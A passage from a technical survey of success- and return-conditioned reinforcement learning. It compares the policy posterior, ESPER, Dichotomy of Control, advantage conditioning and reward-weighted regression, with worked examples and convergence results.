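Levine's version uses a plain entropy bonus in place of the penalty. The two are equivalent if every state has the same number of actions and every episode has the same length. Otherwise, the bonus can favor states with more actions. If one room has 100 buttons that each give a reward of 1, and another has a single button that gives 5, then at temperature 1 the first room scores 1 + log 100 = 5.61, and the agent chooses it 65% of the time. With the penalty and a behaviour policy that presses the buttons at random, the extra buttons add nothing to the score, and the agent chooses the first room 1.8% of the time.

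Lowering the temperature shrinks both distortions. At 0.5, the agent with the entropy bonus enters the room of 100 buttons only 3% of the time. With the KL penalty, the earlier bound for deterministic tasks extends to random ones by the same argument. If $\pi^*$ is a policy with the highest expected return, the corrected policy loses at most

$$T\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[\sum_t \log\frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_0(a_t \mid s_t)}\right].$$

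Exact inference has no such bound in a random environment.

### Weighing whole policies

*MDP Planning as Policy Inference* avoids the entropy term by making the policy itself the unknown. Its author, David Tolpin, considers every deterministic policy, meaning every rule that assigns one fixed action to each state. Write $J(\pi)$ for a policy's expected return. The posterior and the action probabilities it implies are

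$$p(\pi) \propto \exp(J(\pi)), \qquad p^*(a \mid s) = \sum_{\pi:\,\pi(s)=a} p(\pi).$$

Because $J$ already averages over chance, a lucky win can't inflate a policy's weight. At any temperature, the most probable policy is the one with the highest expected return. Tolpin interprets the remaining randomness as uncertainty about which policy the agent prefers, and larger rewards as stronger preferences.

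In a task with one decision, this gives the same action probabilities as the soft Bellman equation. Tolpin compares both with exact inference in an example with two actions, each of which pays either 1 or nothing. If they pay 1 with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the policy posterior chooses the better action 69.0% of the time and exact inference chooses it 68.5% of the time. The difference grows with the size of the prize. If the prize is 10, the figures are 99.97% and 90%. Exact inference then gives a win so much more weight than a loss that it amounts to conditioning on winning, and 90% of wins follow the better action.

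In Tolpin's other example, the policy posterior and the soft Bellman equation give different results. An agent in a room can leave and collect 1, or wait and collect nothing. After waiting, it returns to the room half the time, and otherwise the episode ends. There are only two deterministic policies, always leaving and always waiting, with returns of 1 and 0. The policy posterior therefore assigns leaving a probability of $e/(1+e)$, or 73%, however often waiting leads back to the room.

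The soft Bellman equation with an entropy bonus gives a 55% probability of leaving the room. An agent that chooses afresh on each visit can wait now and still leave later, which is a legitimate reason for a lower probability. But each return to the room also earns another entropy bonus, and the room's soft value is 1.60 even though an episode's total reward cannot exceed 1. Replacing the bonus with a penalty for deviating from a random behaviour policy removes this second effect and raises the probability of leaving to 65%.

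The policy posterior has its own weakness in states the agent rarely visits. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance, whatever it does, of reaching a room where it must choose between guaranteed rewards of 5 and 1. Choosing 1 lowers a policy's expected return by only 0.04, so the posterior barely favors policies that choose 5. The table compares the three methods at temperature 1, using an entropy bonus for the soft Bellman equation.

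| Choice | Exact inference | Soft Bellman equation | Policy posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling in the running example | 94% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Leaving the room to collect 1 | 42% | 55% | 73% |
| Taking 5 over 1 in the rarely visited room | 98.2% | 98.2% | 51% |

An agent that follows $p^*$ acts almost at random in the rare room, even though it is now certain to receive whatever it chooses. It can avoid this by computing a new posterior from the state it has reached.

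Adding up the probabilities of policies can also make it harder to see which one is best. In the mountain race, if the rewards are the logarithms of the success probabilities, a policy that takes the ridge and goes up has a higher weight than any forest policy. But four policies take the forest and only two take the ridge and go up, because each policy also specifies what to do at the fork it never reaches. The total probability of taking the ridge is 40%, the same as under ordinary conditioning. The most probable policy is still the best one, but finding it requires ordinary maximization.

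Most tasks have too many policies to list, so Tolpin approximates the posterior by running ten candidates side by side and copying the ones that have collected the most reward. This can reintroduce luck if each candidate faces its own chance events, because a lucky candidate looks like a good one. The program therefore ensures that any two candidates that take the same action on the same visit to a state move to the same next state.

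Tolpin checked the effect on a slippery grid, where the agent starts directly below a swamp that costs 5 and diagonally below a goal that pays 5. Moves go in the intended direction only half the time. The careful choice is to step down, away from the swamp, and the agent mostly did so when all candidates faced the same random outcomes. When each candidate faced its own random outcomes, the agent often moved right towards the goal, risking a slip into the swamp.

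## Correcting the target by removing luck from it

Holding the environment fixed corrects the inference but gives up plain imitation, because a model trained on successful episodes reproduces the posterior policy. Other methods keep imitation and change the label. The model still learns to predict recorded actions from a description of how the episode went, but the description leaves out the effects of chance.

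### When a policy can reach its goal every time

A label can be any summary of an episode, such as its return, its final state or a code assigned by a neural network. Write $z$ for the label the designer asks for, and $h_t$ for everything that has happened up to and including the state at step $t$. Paster and colleagues call a goal consistently achievable if the policy conditioned on it produces that outcome in every episode. Their theorem, the basis of the earlier check for luck in the records, says that this happens if and only if

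$$P(s_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t, z) = P(s_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t)$$

at every step.

The condition is enough because the probability that the new policy produces a particular episode is a product, with one factor for each action and one for each transition. Training sets the action factors to the frequencies found among recorded episodes labelled $z$. By assumption, the true transition factors also match the frequencies in those episodes. The policy therefore generates episodes in the same proportions as they occur among those labelled $z$, all of which reached the goal, so the new episodes will reach it too. In the running example with a target of 10, the action factor matches but the transition factor does not.

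The other direction is too strong as published. Suppose a fair coin sends the agent to one of two rooms. In the first room, every action succeeds. In the second, only one of two actions succeeds, and the behaviour policy picks it half the time. The success-conditioned policy always picks the right action, so it succeeds every time. But two thirds of the recorded successes come from the first room, so knowing that an episode succeeded changes the predicted odds of the coin toss. The published proof goes wrong by applying a fact about episodes from the new policy to the recorded ones. A consistently achievable goal requires only that knowing the label not rule out any next state that could otherwise occur. A target of 10 fails even this weaker condition, because it rules out losing.

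### Asking for an average instead of a return

In the running example, the return depends on the coin but the choice of action does not, so we can label each episode with the average return of its action. Of 1,000 episodes, the 500 safe ones are labelled 5 and the 500 gambles are labelled 1, whether they won or lost. An agent conditioned on the label 5 therefore plays safe every time and averages 5, compared with 4.33 after one round of conditioning on the faithful label.

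A raw target of 5 gave the same policy, but the designer had to know already that 5 was the best achievable average. Here 5 is the highest label in the data, so asking for the highest label gives the right policy, even though the same approach failed for the return-conditioned agent.

The new labels also solve Brandfonbrener and colleagues' two-action problem, in which no target return works because the behaviour policy usually chose the bad action. If we label the good episodes with their average return of 0.9 and the bad ones with 0.1, an agent conditioned on 0.9 always takes the good action. How often the behaviour policy chose the bad action no longer matters, because no bad episode has the label 0.9.

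In a task with one decision, the obvious way to group episodes is by action. In a longer task, the grouping has to depend on how the agent behaved but not on how chance events turned out.

### How ESPER learns the groups

Paster and colleagues' method, ESPER, learns the groups in three phases.

1. **Adversarial clustering.** One network reads an episode and assigns it to a cluster $c$. A second network uses the cluster to help predict the agent's actions, and a third uses it to help predict the next state. Training adjusts the clusters to help the second network and hinder the third, by minimizing

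$$-\beta_{\text{act}} \log P(a_t \mid s_t, c) + \beta_{\text{adv}} \log P(s_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t, c).$$

2. **Averaging.** Another network learns to predict the return from the cluster. It minimizes squared error, for which the best prediction is the cluster's average return.
3. **Policy training.** A Decision Transformer learns to predict actions as before, but with the estimated average in place of the observed return.

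In the first phase, training improves the next-state predictor while changing the clusters to make its predictions worse. If a cluster held only winning gambles, the predictor could use it to forecast each win, so training would break the cluster up. Without the action term, the network could satisfy the other term by putting every episode into one cluster. That cluster would carry no information about luck, but in the running example every episode would be labelled 3, and asking for 3 would reproduce the behaviour policy.

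Paster and colleagues tested ESPER on their gambling task, their version of 2048 and Connect Four. The Connect Four opponent plays perfectly, except that 20% of the time it fails to place a piece in the rightmost column when it should. The agent moves first, so it can force a win with careful play. It can also try to stack four pieces on the right, which works only if the opponent fails to block. Half of the data came from a player that was optimal apart from occasional random moves, and half from one that only stacked on the right. The data record a win the same way whether the player forced it or got lucky.

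The table gives each method's best average score over three training runs, where 1 is the maximum.

| Task | ESPER | Decision Transformer | Conservative Q-Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | 1.00 | −0.02 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 2048 | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.70 |

The size of ESPER's lead in Connect Four is uncertain. The paper's text gives the return-conditioned agent's average as no more than 0.2, but its results table gives 0.80. A simpler network without a transformer scored 0.24. ESPER scored higher than all three figures.

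ESPER's average results also stayed closer to the targets. In the game 2048, a designer could set the agent's success rate anywhere from about 30% to 80% by changing the target. More data brought the results even closer to the targets.

In a deterministic environment, using the cluster as an input doesn't improve next-state prediction, so each episode can have its own cluster. The label is then the episode's return, and ESPER becomes ordinary return conditioning. On nine standard datasets of simulated robot movement, ESPER's scores were mostly close to Decision Transformer's.

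The clustering is fragile. It needs a reasonably good model of the environment, and adversarial training is sensitive to its settings. Paster and colleagues tuned the number of clusters and the weight on the action term separately for each task. Different training runs can also produce different clusters from the same data, which affects the final policy.

### Dichotomy of Control

Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *Dichotomy of Control*, turn the same idea into an explicit constraint. Their policy receives a latent variable $z$, a learned code that summarizes the rest of the episode. The code may reveal what the agent will do, but its mutual information $I$ with each reward and next state must be zero, given the history and the action:

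$$I(r_t; z \mid h_t, a_t) = 0, \qquad I(s_{t+1}; z \mid h_t, a_t) = 0.$$

In the running example, a code that stands for "gamble" passes, but one that records the return fails because it reveals how the coin landed.

An earlier approach, a variational autoencoder, penalizes all the information the code holds about the future. Yang and colleagues argue that no penalty size works well. A large penalty removes information about the agent's actions, so the policy can't learn distinct behaviours, and a small one leaves information about luck in the code.

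Computing mutual information directly is hard, so the method uses a contrastive loss, which compares real outcomes with random alternatives. A scoring network $f$ sees the code, the history and the action, and tries to give the reward and next state that really followed a higher score than pairs drawn at random from the data. Its objective is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[f(r_t, s_{t+1}, z, h_t, a_t) - \log \mathbb{E}_{\tilde r, \tilde s}\left[\exp f(\tilde r, \tilde s, z, h_t, a_t)\right]\right],$$

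where $\tilde r$ and $\tilde s$ are the random alternatives. The scoring network maximizes this quantity, while the network that writes the codes minimizes it and also tries to make the recorded actions easy to predict. If a code helps to pick out the real outcome, the score rises and training removes that information. At the scoring network's best, the quantity equals the mutual information plus a constant that the codes can't change.

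Two additional networks let the program choose a code itself, so the designer doesn't have to choose a target return. One network learns which codes are plausible from the starting state, and the other learns $V(z)$, the average return of episodes with each code. At run time, the program samples many codes, keeps the one with the highest $V(z)$, and conditions the policy on it. In the running example, it would choose "safe", with a value of 5, over "gamble", with a value of 1.

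Yang and colleagues prove that the policy's true expected return then equals $V(z)$. The argument is the same as for consistently achievable goals, except that it uses a promised average instead of a promised outcome. It assumes that the constraints hold exactly, that the data reflect the environment's true probabilities, and that the networks make no errors. The result guarantees an accurate forecast but not an optimal policy, since a code that never varies would satisfy the constraints and reproduce the behaviour policy.

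The first experiment used the two-action problem above, with the good action's success rate ranging from 90% down to 50%. The better the action was, the less often the behaviour policy chose it. Trained on 1,000 samples, the return-conditioned policy took each action half the time, for an average return of 0.5 at every success rate. Dichotomy of Control came close to the optimum, which is 0.9 when the good action succeeds 90% of the time.

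The second experiment used FrozenLake, a small grid on which the agent may slip sideways. Yang and colleagues collected 100 episodes at each level of slipperiness from a trained agent, replacing some of its actions with random ones. With 30% random actions, all the methods did about equally well. With 50%, Dichotomy of Control did best at every level of slipperiness. With 70%, Decision Transformer and the autoencoder did little better than copying the data, while Dichotomy of Control still performed reasonably well. On simulated robots with noise added to their actions, Dichotomy of Control and the autoencoder generally beat Decision Transformer, and Dichotomy of Control's advantage was clearest on harder tasks such as controlling a humanoid.

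One of Yang and colleagues' criticisms of ESPER is that its theorem originally covered policies without memory, for which it is false. Suppose an agent makes two yes-or-no choices, and a cluster contains the episodes "yes, yes" and "no, no". A policy without memory picks each answer half the time at both steps, so half of its episodes are "yes, no" or "no, yes", which are not in the cluster. Paster and colleagues accepted the correction, and their theorem now requires memory. The guarantee for Dichotomy of Control holds without memory if rewards and transitions depend only on the current state and action. The policy then visits each state and takes each action as often as the recorded episodes did, so its average return is the same.

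Another criticism is that ESPER's condition covers random transitions but not random rewards. If a reward depends on a coin flip and the next state doesn't include the result, the next-state predictor can't detect when a cluster groups together trajectories that won the flip. A designer can avoid this by including the reward in the next state.

The last criticism is that two very different behaviours may have the same average return, and a policy conditioned on that average will blend them. This is harmless in the exact theory, because merging two luck-free clusters gives another luck-free cluster, and the guarantee about averages still applies. But blending is a problem for a network that outputs a single compromise action. If a car can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, averaging the two steering angles can steer it into the obstacle.

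### Modelling the policy and the world separately

*Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (Villaflor, Huang and colleagues, 2022) separates the agent's behaviour from chance by training a model for each. In its driving application, a policy code might stand for following closely or keeping a distance, and a world code for the car ahead braking or driving on. Each code has at most four binary digits, so the program can simulate every pair of codes, at most 256 in total. It selects the policy code whose worst simulated return is highest, takes one action, and repeats the search.

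In a test on a straight road, a car follows another that either brakes hard at the last moment or speeds up, with equal probability. The car behind earns reward for distance and loses 100 if it crashes.

| Method | Average return | Trips without a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Separate models | 78.5 | 100% |
| Decision Transformer, highest recorded return | 28.5 | 50% |
| Decision Transformer, best controller's average return | 68.9 | 100% |
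| Decision Transformer, hand-tuned target | 73.4 | 100% |
| Plain imitation | 58.0 | 100% |

When conditioned on the highest return in the data, Decision Transformer crashed every time the car ahead braked. Conditioning it instead on 78.6, the average return of the best controller in the data, prevented crashes but made it drive too cautiously when the road was clear.

Choosing the best worst case isn't the same as maximizing expected return. It gives the right answer in the running example, where the gamble's worst payment is 0. But it would also turn down a gamble that paid 100 nine times out of ten and 4 otherwise, in favor of a certain 5. Villaflor and colleagues want this caution because crashes are so harmful. Maximizing expected return would also require the probability of each world code.

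Yang and colleagues object that these codes can still contain luck. The objection is fair for the policy code, which the model learns from whole episodes. For example, a code for "drive on" may describe drivers who drove on because the car ahead did. The search reduces this problem by testing each policy code in both favorable and unfavorable worlds.

### Conditioning on advantage

A designer can label single actions instead of whole episodes. The natural label is the advantage, which Pan and Schölkopf identify as the part of the return due to skill. In the running example, the advantage is +2 for the safe action and −2 for the gamble. An agent conditioned on a positive advantage always plays safe.

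Frans, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, prove that this kind of conditioning never lowers the expected return. They multiply each action's old probability by $f(A)$, where $f$ is never negative and never falls as the advantage $A$ rises. The average advantage under the old policy is zero in every state. Under the new policy it is

$$\frac{\sum_a \pi_0(a \mid s)\, f(A(s,a))\, A(s,a)}{\sum_a \pi_0(a \mid s)\, f(A(s,a))} = \frac{\text{Cov}(f(A), A)}{\mathbb{E}[f(A)]},$$

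and the covariance can't be negative, because $f(A)$ and $A$ rise together. An update that helps in every state also helps over a whole episode, by the same step-by-step argument as for success conditioning.

Their method also lets the designer adjust the strength of the update at run time. One network learns to predict actions both with and without the label $o$, and the program then samples from

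$$\pi_w(a \mid s) \propto \pi_0(a \mid s) \left(\frac{\pi_0(a \mid s, o)}{\pi_0(a \mid s)}\right)^w.$$

Ordinary conditioning has $w = 1$. With the faithful label in the running example, raising $w$ to 2 increases the probability of playing safe from 83% to 96%. With a target return of 10, no value of $w$ above zero helps, because conditioning on that target makes the gamble more likely. When Frans and colleagues applied the method to reaching goals, setting $w$ to 3 raised the success rate from 4% to 30% in one large maze and from 13% to 37% in a cube-moving task. Both tasks were simulated. The proof assumes exact advantages and exact sampling.

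The robotics company Physical Intelligence uses advantage conditioning on real robots. *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. A separate network, the value function, estimates how many steps remain until the task succeeds, with a large penalty for failure. The training program uses the value function to estimate each action's advantage, then adds "Advantage: positive" to the model's input if the estimate exceeds a threshold and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. Human corrections always get the positive label. The robot then runs with the positive label, and its new attempts join the training data for the next round.

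The RECAP recipe more than doubled the number of tasks robots completed per hour when making espresso or folding varied laundry, and roughly halved their failure rate. In one test, the shirt started in a position that often led the earlier model to fold it with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. Robots trained with RECAP also folded more T-shirts per hour than those trained with two standard methods on the same data. *ExToken* (2026), a later paper on training robot models of this kind, notes that the recipe can learn from poor attempts as well as from demonstrations.

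Some luck remains in RECAP's labels. The true advantage averages over everything that might follow an action, but the program sees only what did follow. It adds up the rewards over the next 50 steps, adds the estimated value of the state reached, and subtracts the estimated value of the starting state. In the first stage of training, it uses the rest of the episode instead of 50 steps. The running example shows the difference:

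| Episode | Episodes in 1,000 | True advantage | Estimate from one episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 500 | +2 | +2 |
| Gamble, won | 50 | −2 | +7 |
| Gamble, lost | 450 | −2 | −3 |

With a threshold of zero, the winning gambles count as positive, which gives the same policy as conditioning on a return of at least 5. With a threshold of 3, the winning gambles are the only positive episodes, and the agent gambles every time. Amin and colleagues set the threshold so that about 40% of a robot's attempts counted as positive in most tasks, but only about 10% in T-shirt folding, where they wanted more speed. A stricter threshold gives luck more influence, but a short window limits this because the value function averages over whatever happens after the window.

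### The estimate that prediction was meant to avoid

Most of these repairs estimate expected returns, although conditioning on success was attractive partly because it seemed to avoid doing so. ESPER fits an average return to each cluster, Dichotomy of Control learns $V(z)$, and RECAP starts by training a value function. In the running example, anyone who has worked out the labels 5 and 1 already knows that safe is better and could choose it without training a policy.

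A label computed from one episode alone can't avoid this. In a second dataset where the gamble wins nine times out of ten, gambling would be the best choice. A winning gamble looks the same in both datasets, yet it should get a low label in the first and a high one in the second. The datasets differ only in how often the gamble loses, so any correct label has to take the losses into account.

Frans and colleagues' goal-reaching method trains no value function, but its two action predictors together still provide the estimate, because the ratio that the method raises to the power $w$ is the success ratio from Bayes' rule.

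Supervised prediction is still useful despite this concession. These methods mostly estimate the value of behaviour that the records contain, which is an ordinary regression problem. Reinforcement learning often has to value actions that the records lack, and Frans and colleagues note that such estimates tend to be too high. Prediction is also a convenient way to turn the estimates into a policy. Amin and colleagues chose it partly because many reinforcement learning methods need the probability of each movement, which is hard to get from the process their model uses to generate movements.

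In return, the designer accepts a limit on how good the policy can be. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their method, unlike dynamic programming, doesn't join the good parts of different episodes. The evidence on which approach performs better is mixed. ESPER beat Conservative Q-Learning in Connect Four and 2048. But on a simulated town-driving benchmark, the value-based method IQL completed 99.0% of routes, compared with 96.3% for Villaflor and colleagues' separate models and 92.0% for a Decision Transformer conditioned on the highest return.

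Luck can also inflate an estimated average. If the records contain a single gamble, there is a one in ten chance that it won, in which case its label will be 10 and an agent that asks for the highest label will gamble every time. With 20 recorded gambles, the chance that their average exceeds 5 is less than one in a million. More data therefore corrects this error, although it never helped the agent that conditioned on raw returns.

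The faithful label requires no separate estimate because training averages over wins and losses, but it yields a smaller improvement in each round.

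## Repeating the update until the policy is optimal

One round of conditioning on the faithful label raised the average return in the running example from 3 to 4.33, but the agent still gambled one time in six. We can repeat the update by running the new policy, recording new episodes and conditioning again. With exact updates and a single goal, repetition leads to the best policy that the original actions allow, even in a stochastic environment, though it may take a very large number of rounds. A common variant that trains one policy for many goals can stop improving too early or even get worse.

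### Two steps that never lower the objective

Expectation-maximization is a method for fitting a model when part of the data is hidden. In *Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning*, Dayan and Hinton (1997) showed that a learning rule Hinton had proposed in 1989 is a form of it. Under certain conditions, the rule is guaranteed to raise the average return even when it changes the policy's parameters a lot. In *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-Weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*, Peters and Schaal (2007) generalized the idea for robots, for which trying out policies at random is impractical.

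Reward-weighted regression weights each recorded action by the return that followed it. It then fits a new policy to the weighted actions, collects new episodes with that policy, and repeats.

To see why the average return can't fall, suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1. Write $G(\tau)$ for the return of a trajectory $\tau$, $P_\pi(\tau)$ for its probability under a policy, and $J(\pi)$ for the policy's expected return. For any distribution $q$ over trajectories with positive returns,

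$$\log J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_q\left[\log\frac{P_\pi(\tau)\,G(\tau)}{q(\tau)}\right] + \text{KL}(q \,\|\, q_\pi), \qquad q_\pi(\tau) = \frac{P_\pi(\tau)\,G(\tau)}{J(\pi)}.$$

1. In the expectation step, set $q$ to $q_\pi$ for the current policy. These are the current policy's own trajectories, weighted by their returns. The KL divergence is now zero, so the average on the right equals $\log J$ for the current policy.
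2. In the maximization step, keep $q$ fixed and choose the policy that makes that average as large as possible. The environment's probabilities don't depend on the policy, so this only requires predicting the weighted actions as well as possible, which is supervised learning.

The maximization step can't lower the average, and a KL divergence can't be negative, so the new policy's expected return is at least as high as the old one's. This holds even when the policy changes a lot.

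Fitting a policy to weighted episodes also produced the risk-seeking posterior policy, but here the weights are the returns rather than their exponentials.

### Repetition perfects whatever it measures

In the running example, playing safe returns five times as much as gambling on average, so weighting by return multiplies the odds of playing safe by five in every round. Weighting by the exponential of the return, at temperature 1, instead multiplies the odds of gambling by about 15.

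| Rounds | Gambling, weighted by return | Average return | Gambling, weighted by exponentiated return | Average return | Episodes labelled optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 3.00 | 50% | 3.00 | 5.34% |
| 1 | 1/6 | 4.33 | 94% | 1.25 | 9.42% |
| 2 | 1/26 | 4.85 | 99.5% | 1.02 | 9.96% |
| 3 | 1/126 | 4.97 | 99.97% | 1.00 | 10.00% |

The last column gives the share of episodes that the exponential label marks as optimal when both policies in that calculation start from the same behaviour policy. This share rises in every round, as expectation-maximization guarantees, while the agent's average return falls towards 1. Repeating the update can't correct a poor measure of success, because it only makes the agent score higher on that measure.

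Designers have often used exponentials here because the method needs positive weights and exponentials are always positive. In *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*, Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021) correct an earlier claim by Peters and Schaal that a class of increasing transformations would leave the best policy unchanged. Their counterexample is a choice between a guaranteed reward of 1 and a gamble that gives 2 with probability 1/3 and 0 otherwise. The guaranteed reward has the higher average, 1 against 2/3. If each reward $r$ becomes $3^r$, the averages become 3 and 11/3, so the gamble becomes the better choice.

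As before, exponentiating an action's average return instead of each observed return avoids this problem. Eysenbach and colleagues note that most methods of this kind weight actions by the exponential of an estimated average, but that the estimate often comes from recorded returns. An estimate based on a single episode includes that episode's luck, which the exponential magnifies.

Adding a constant to every return is a safer way to make them positive, but it slows learning. In the running example, weighting by return brings the average return within 0.1 of the optimum in three rounds. With the fixed bonus of 90 from earlier, it would take 86 rounds. The designer also needs to know the lowest possible reward before choosing the constant.

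### Why the policy converges

A return that never falls could still stop rising before it reaches the optimum. The proof that it doesn't rests on how the odds between two actions change over many rounds. Write $Q_j(s,a)$ for the expected return after action $a$ in state $s$, if the policy from round $j$ makes the later choices. After $k$ rounds,

$$\frac{\pi_k(a \mid s)}{\pi_k(b \mid s)} = \frac{\pi_0(a \mid s)}{\pi_0(b \mid s)} \prod_{j=0}^{k-1}\frac{Q_j(s,a)}{Q_j(s,b)}.$$

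The 2021 proof by Štrupl and colleagues has four steps:

1. The values never fall from one round to the next and can't exceed the best possible return, so they approach limits.
2. Once the values are close to their limits, any action that is worse than the best one loses ground by at least a fixed factor in each round. These losses compound, so its probability goes to zero.
3. The limiting values are therefore the true values of a policy that takes only the best actions.
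4. A policy that always takes the best action according to its own values satisfies the Bellman optimality equation, the condition that defines an optimal policy.

This also explains how repetition removes incoherence, since each round values an action by the choices that the improved policy will make after it.

The proof assumes that later rewards are discounted, that every reward is positive, and that the starting policy gives every action some probability. It allows continuous states and actions within bounded ranges. Brun and Sun consider only finite sets of states and actions, but they allow rewards of zero, some undiscounted tasks, and starting policies that leave actions out. The policy's value then converges to that of the best policy that uses only the starting policy's actions. Both proofs assume exact values and a policy flexible enough to follow the update exactly.

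Štrupl and colleagues illustrate their result on a small grid of four connected rooms. In results averaged over 100 random starting policies, the policy improved smoothly towards the optimum. The program calculated the values from the known dynamics, so the test doesn't show how well the method works with a limited number of recorded episodes.

### How many rounds it takes

For a task with one decision, Brun and Sun give an explicit limit. Scale the expected returns to between 0 and 1, and write $p^*$ for the starting probability of the best action and $\rho$ for the ratio of its expected return to that of the second-best. The policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum after

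$$\frac{1}{\log \rho}\log\frac{1-p^*}{p^*\varepsilon}$$

rounds. In the running example, $\rho$ is 5 and $p^*$ is 0.5. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.01, which is 0.1 in the original units, the formula gives 2.9, and the policy does get that close in the third round. Because the error appears inside a logarithm, each extra digit of accuracy costs a fixed number of rounds.

That number is large if the best two actions are almost equally likely to succeed. With Russo's two slot machines, which succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, the agent takes 230 rounds to reach the point where it picks the better machine 99% of the time. Brun and Sun therefore give a second limit, $\log(1/p^*)/\varepsilon$, that doesn't depend on how close the actions are.

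Tasks with many decisions are harder, because an action that will eventually be the best may rarely lead to success at first. Suppose that in the card game Douglas and colleagues used to illustrate incoherence, winning with diamonds requires 20 in a row. Opening with a heart still wins half the time. Under random play, a player who opens with a diamond wins about once in 524,000 games, so one round of conditioning cuts the probability of that opening from a half to about 1 in 262,000.

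After that round, the policy always follows an opening diamond with 19 more, so opening with a diamond always wins. But that is only twice as good as opening with a heart, so the odds of choosing it only double each round. The policy needs 18 more rounds to get back to choosing each opening half the time.

In a longer task, this kind of setback can happen at one decision after another. Brun and Sun prove that the number of rounds needed in a discounted task is at most proportional to $1/\varepsilon^p$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error and the exponent $p$ depends on the task and can be arbitrarily large. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, no state is worth more than 1, and the starting policy's best available action is worth 0.5 in the worst state. Their simplified formula then gives an exponent of about 98, so halving the permitted error would multiply the upper bound on the number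 of rounds by $2^{98}$.

This is a worst-case limit, and typical tasks may converge much faster. Štrupl and colleagues had already shown that with finitely many states and actions, the error eventually shrinks by a constant factor per round, but not when that phase begins. Value iteration and policy iteration, the standard methods for a known environment, reach an error of $\varepsilon$ on discounted tasks in a number of rounds proportional to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

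### One policy for many goals

The convergence proofs cover a single objective, but many systems train one policy that takes a goal as an input. The agent pursues various goals, the algorithm relabels each episode with the outcome it actually reached, and the policy learns to imitate the relabelled episodes. Iterated upside-down reinforcement learning works this way.

Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2022), in *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets*, write the repeated update in a form that makes the difference clear. Leaving out the time limit that the agent also receives, the new policy for a goal $g$ is

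$$\pi_{k+1}(a \mid s,g) \propto \bar\pi_k(a \mid s)\,\bar Q_k(s,a,g).$$

Here $\bar\pi_k$ is the old policy averaged over all requested goals, and $\bar Q_k$ is the chance of reaching $g$ under that mixture. Reward-weighted regression would multiply the old policy for $g$, but relabelled imitation starts from $\bar\pi_k$ and so discards what the policy had learned about $g$ specifically.

The table shows the results of repeating the update in the earlier example with two places, where going left reaches A 60% of the time and going right reaches B 60% of the time. It compares relabelled imitation with the correction by Eysenbach and colleagues, which keeps a separate policy for each goal.

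| Rounds | Going left for A, relabelled imitation | Success rate | Going left for A, corrected | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 58% | 90% | 58.0% |
| 1 | 60% | 52% | 93% | 58.6% |
| 2 | 60% | 52% | 95% | 59.1% |
| Limit | 60% | 52% | 100% | 60.0% |

Štrupl and colleagues ran the same task with 10,000 episodes per round. Even when they started from the optimal policy, which succeeds 60% of the time, performance dropped after one round and never recovered.

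Pooling breaks the first step of the convergence proof. Each round only has to improve on the pooled policy, so the values for a particular goal can fall. Eysenbach and colleagues tested repeated imitation with three actions and three goals. It found the best policy for one goal, but the policies for the other two ended up worse than they started.

It also breaks the second step, because improvements no longer build up from round to round. An action's odds in each round are its odds in the pool multiplied by a single success ratio. Suppose left is the best action for reaching A and right is the best for reaching B, but every action has some chance of reaching each place. The agent can then go left almost every time for A only if the pool already contains almost nothing but left, and right almost every time for B only if it contains almost nothing but right. The pool can't meet both conditions,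 so the policies can't approach the optimum. Štrupl and colleagues prove this for any task in which two goals conflict in this way on the final step.

The conflict disappears with deterministic dynamics because an action that can't reach a goal has a success rate of zero for that goal. Going right would never lead to A, so a single round would remove that action for goal A, however often it appeared in the pool.

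Pooling does the least harm when different goals take the agent to different states, because there is then little to average. If several goals call for the same actions, pooling can even help by providing more data for each. Eysenbach and colleagues saw the harm from an uneven pool in a small navigation task where one goal was requested nine times as often as the other. Both methods learned to reach the common goal efficiently, but only the corrected method learned to reach the rare goal efficiently.

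Their correction is also incomplete in longer tasks, because the success ratio still assumes that the pooled policy will make the later choices. Their proof requires a filter that uses an episode to teach a different goal only if that goal's policy would have produced the episode with almost the same probability, to within a fraction $\varepsilon$. The policy then ends up within $2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$ of the best return, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. At a discount factor of 0.9, this is 180 times $\varepsilon$, so a useful guarantee would require discarding most of the shared data. The method still did well in their main experiments, which left this filter out.

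### Small changes in the odds

A method that converges to the optimum is also fairly stable, because in a discounted task, small changes in the transition probabilities change the best achievable return only slightly. This argument does not apply to relabelled imitation, because its limit need not satisfy the optimality equation in the last step of the proof, so the final policy need not achieve the best return.

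Suppose the agent in the two-place task very occasionally ends up at a third place, C, and 80% of requests are for C. The other requests are split equally between A and B, and the agent starts by choosing at random. If C is twice as likely after going left as after going right, the first round teaches the agent to go left two thirds of the time when asked for C, no matter how rare C is. Most of the pool comes from requests for C, so in the second round the agent goes left 72% of the time when asked for A.

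If C is instead twice as likely after going right, the agent goes left only 46% of the time when asked for A. The chance of reaching C can be one in a billion in both cases. Two almost identical environments therefore produce clearly different policies for a goal that has nothing to do with C.

Štrupl and colleagues (2025) show that the policies can become discontinuous from the second round onwards, as in this example. Their guarantee for nearly deterministic environments holds after any fixed number of rounds, but extending it to unlimited repetition requires further conditions, such as a unique optimal policy in the deterministic environment. Their analysis of a version that mixes each new policy with a uniformly random one doesn't need these conditions.

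### Fresh successes and policy gradients

Developers who train a language model on its own successes must decide how long to train on each batch. Russo shows that this choice determines which algorithm they are running.

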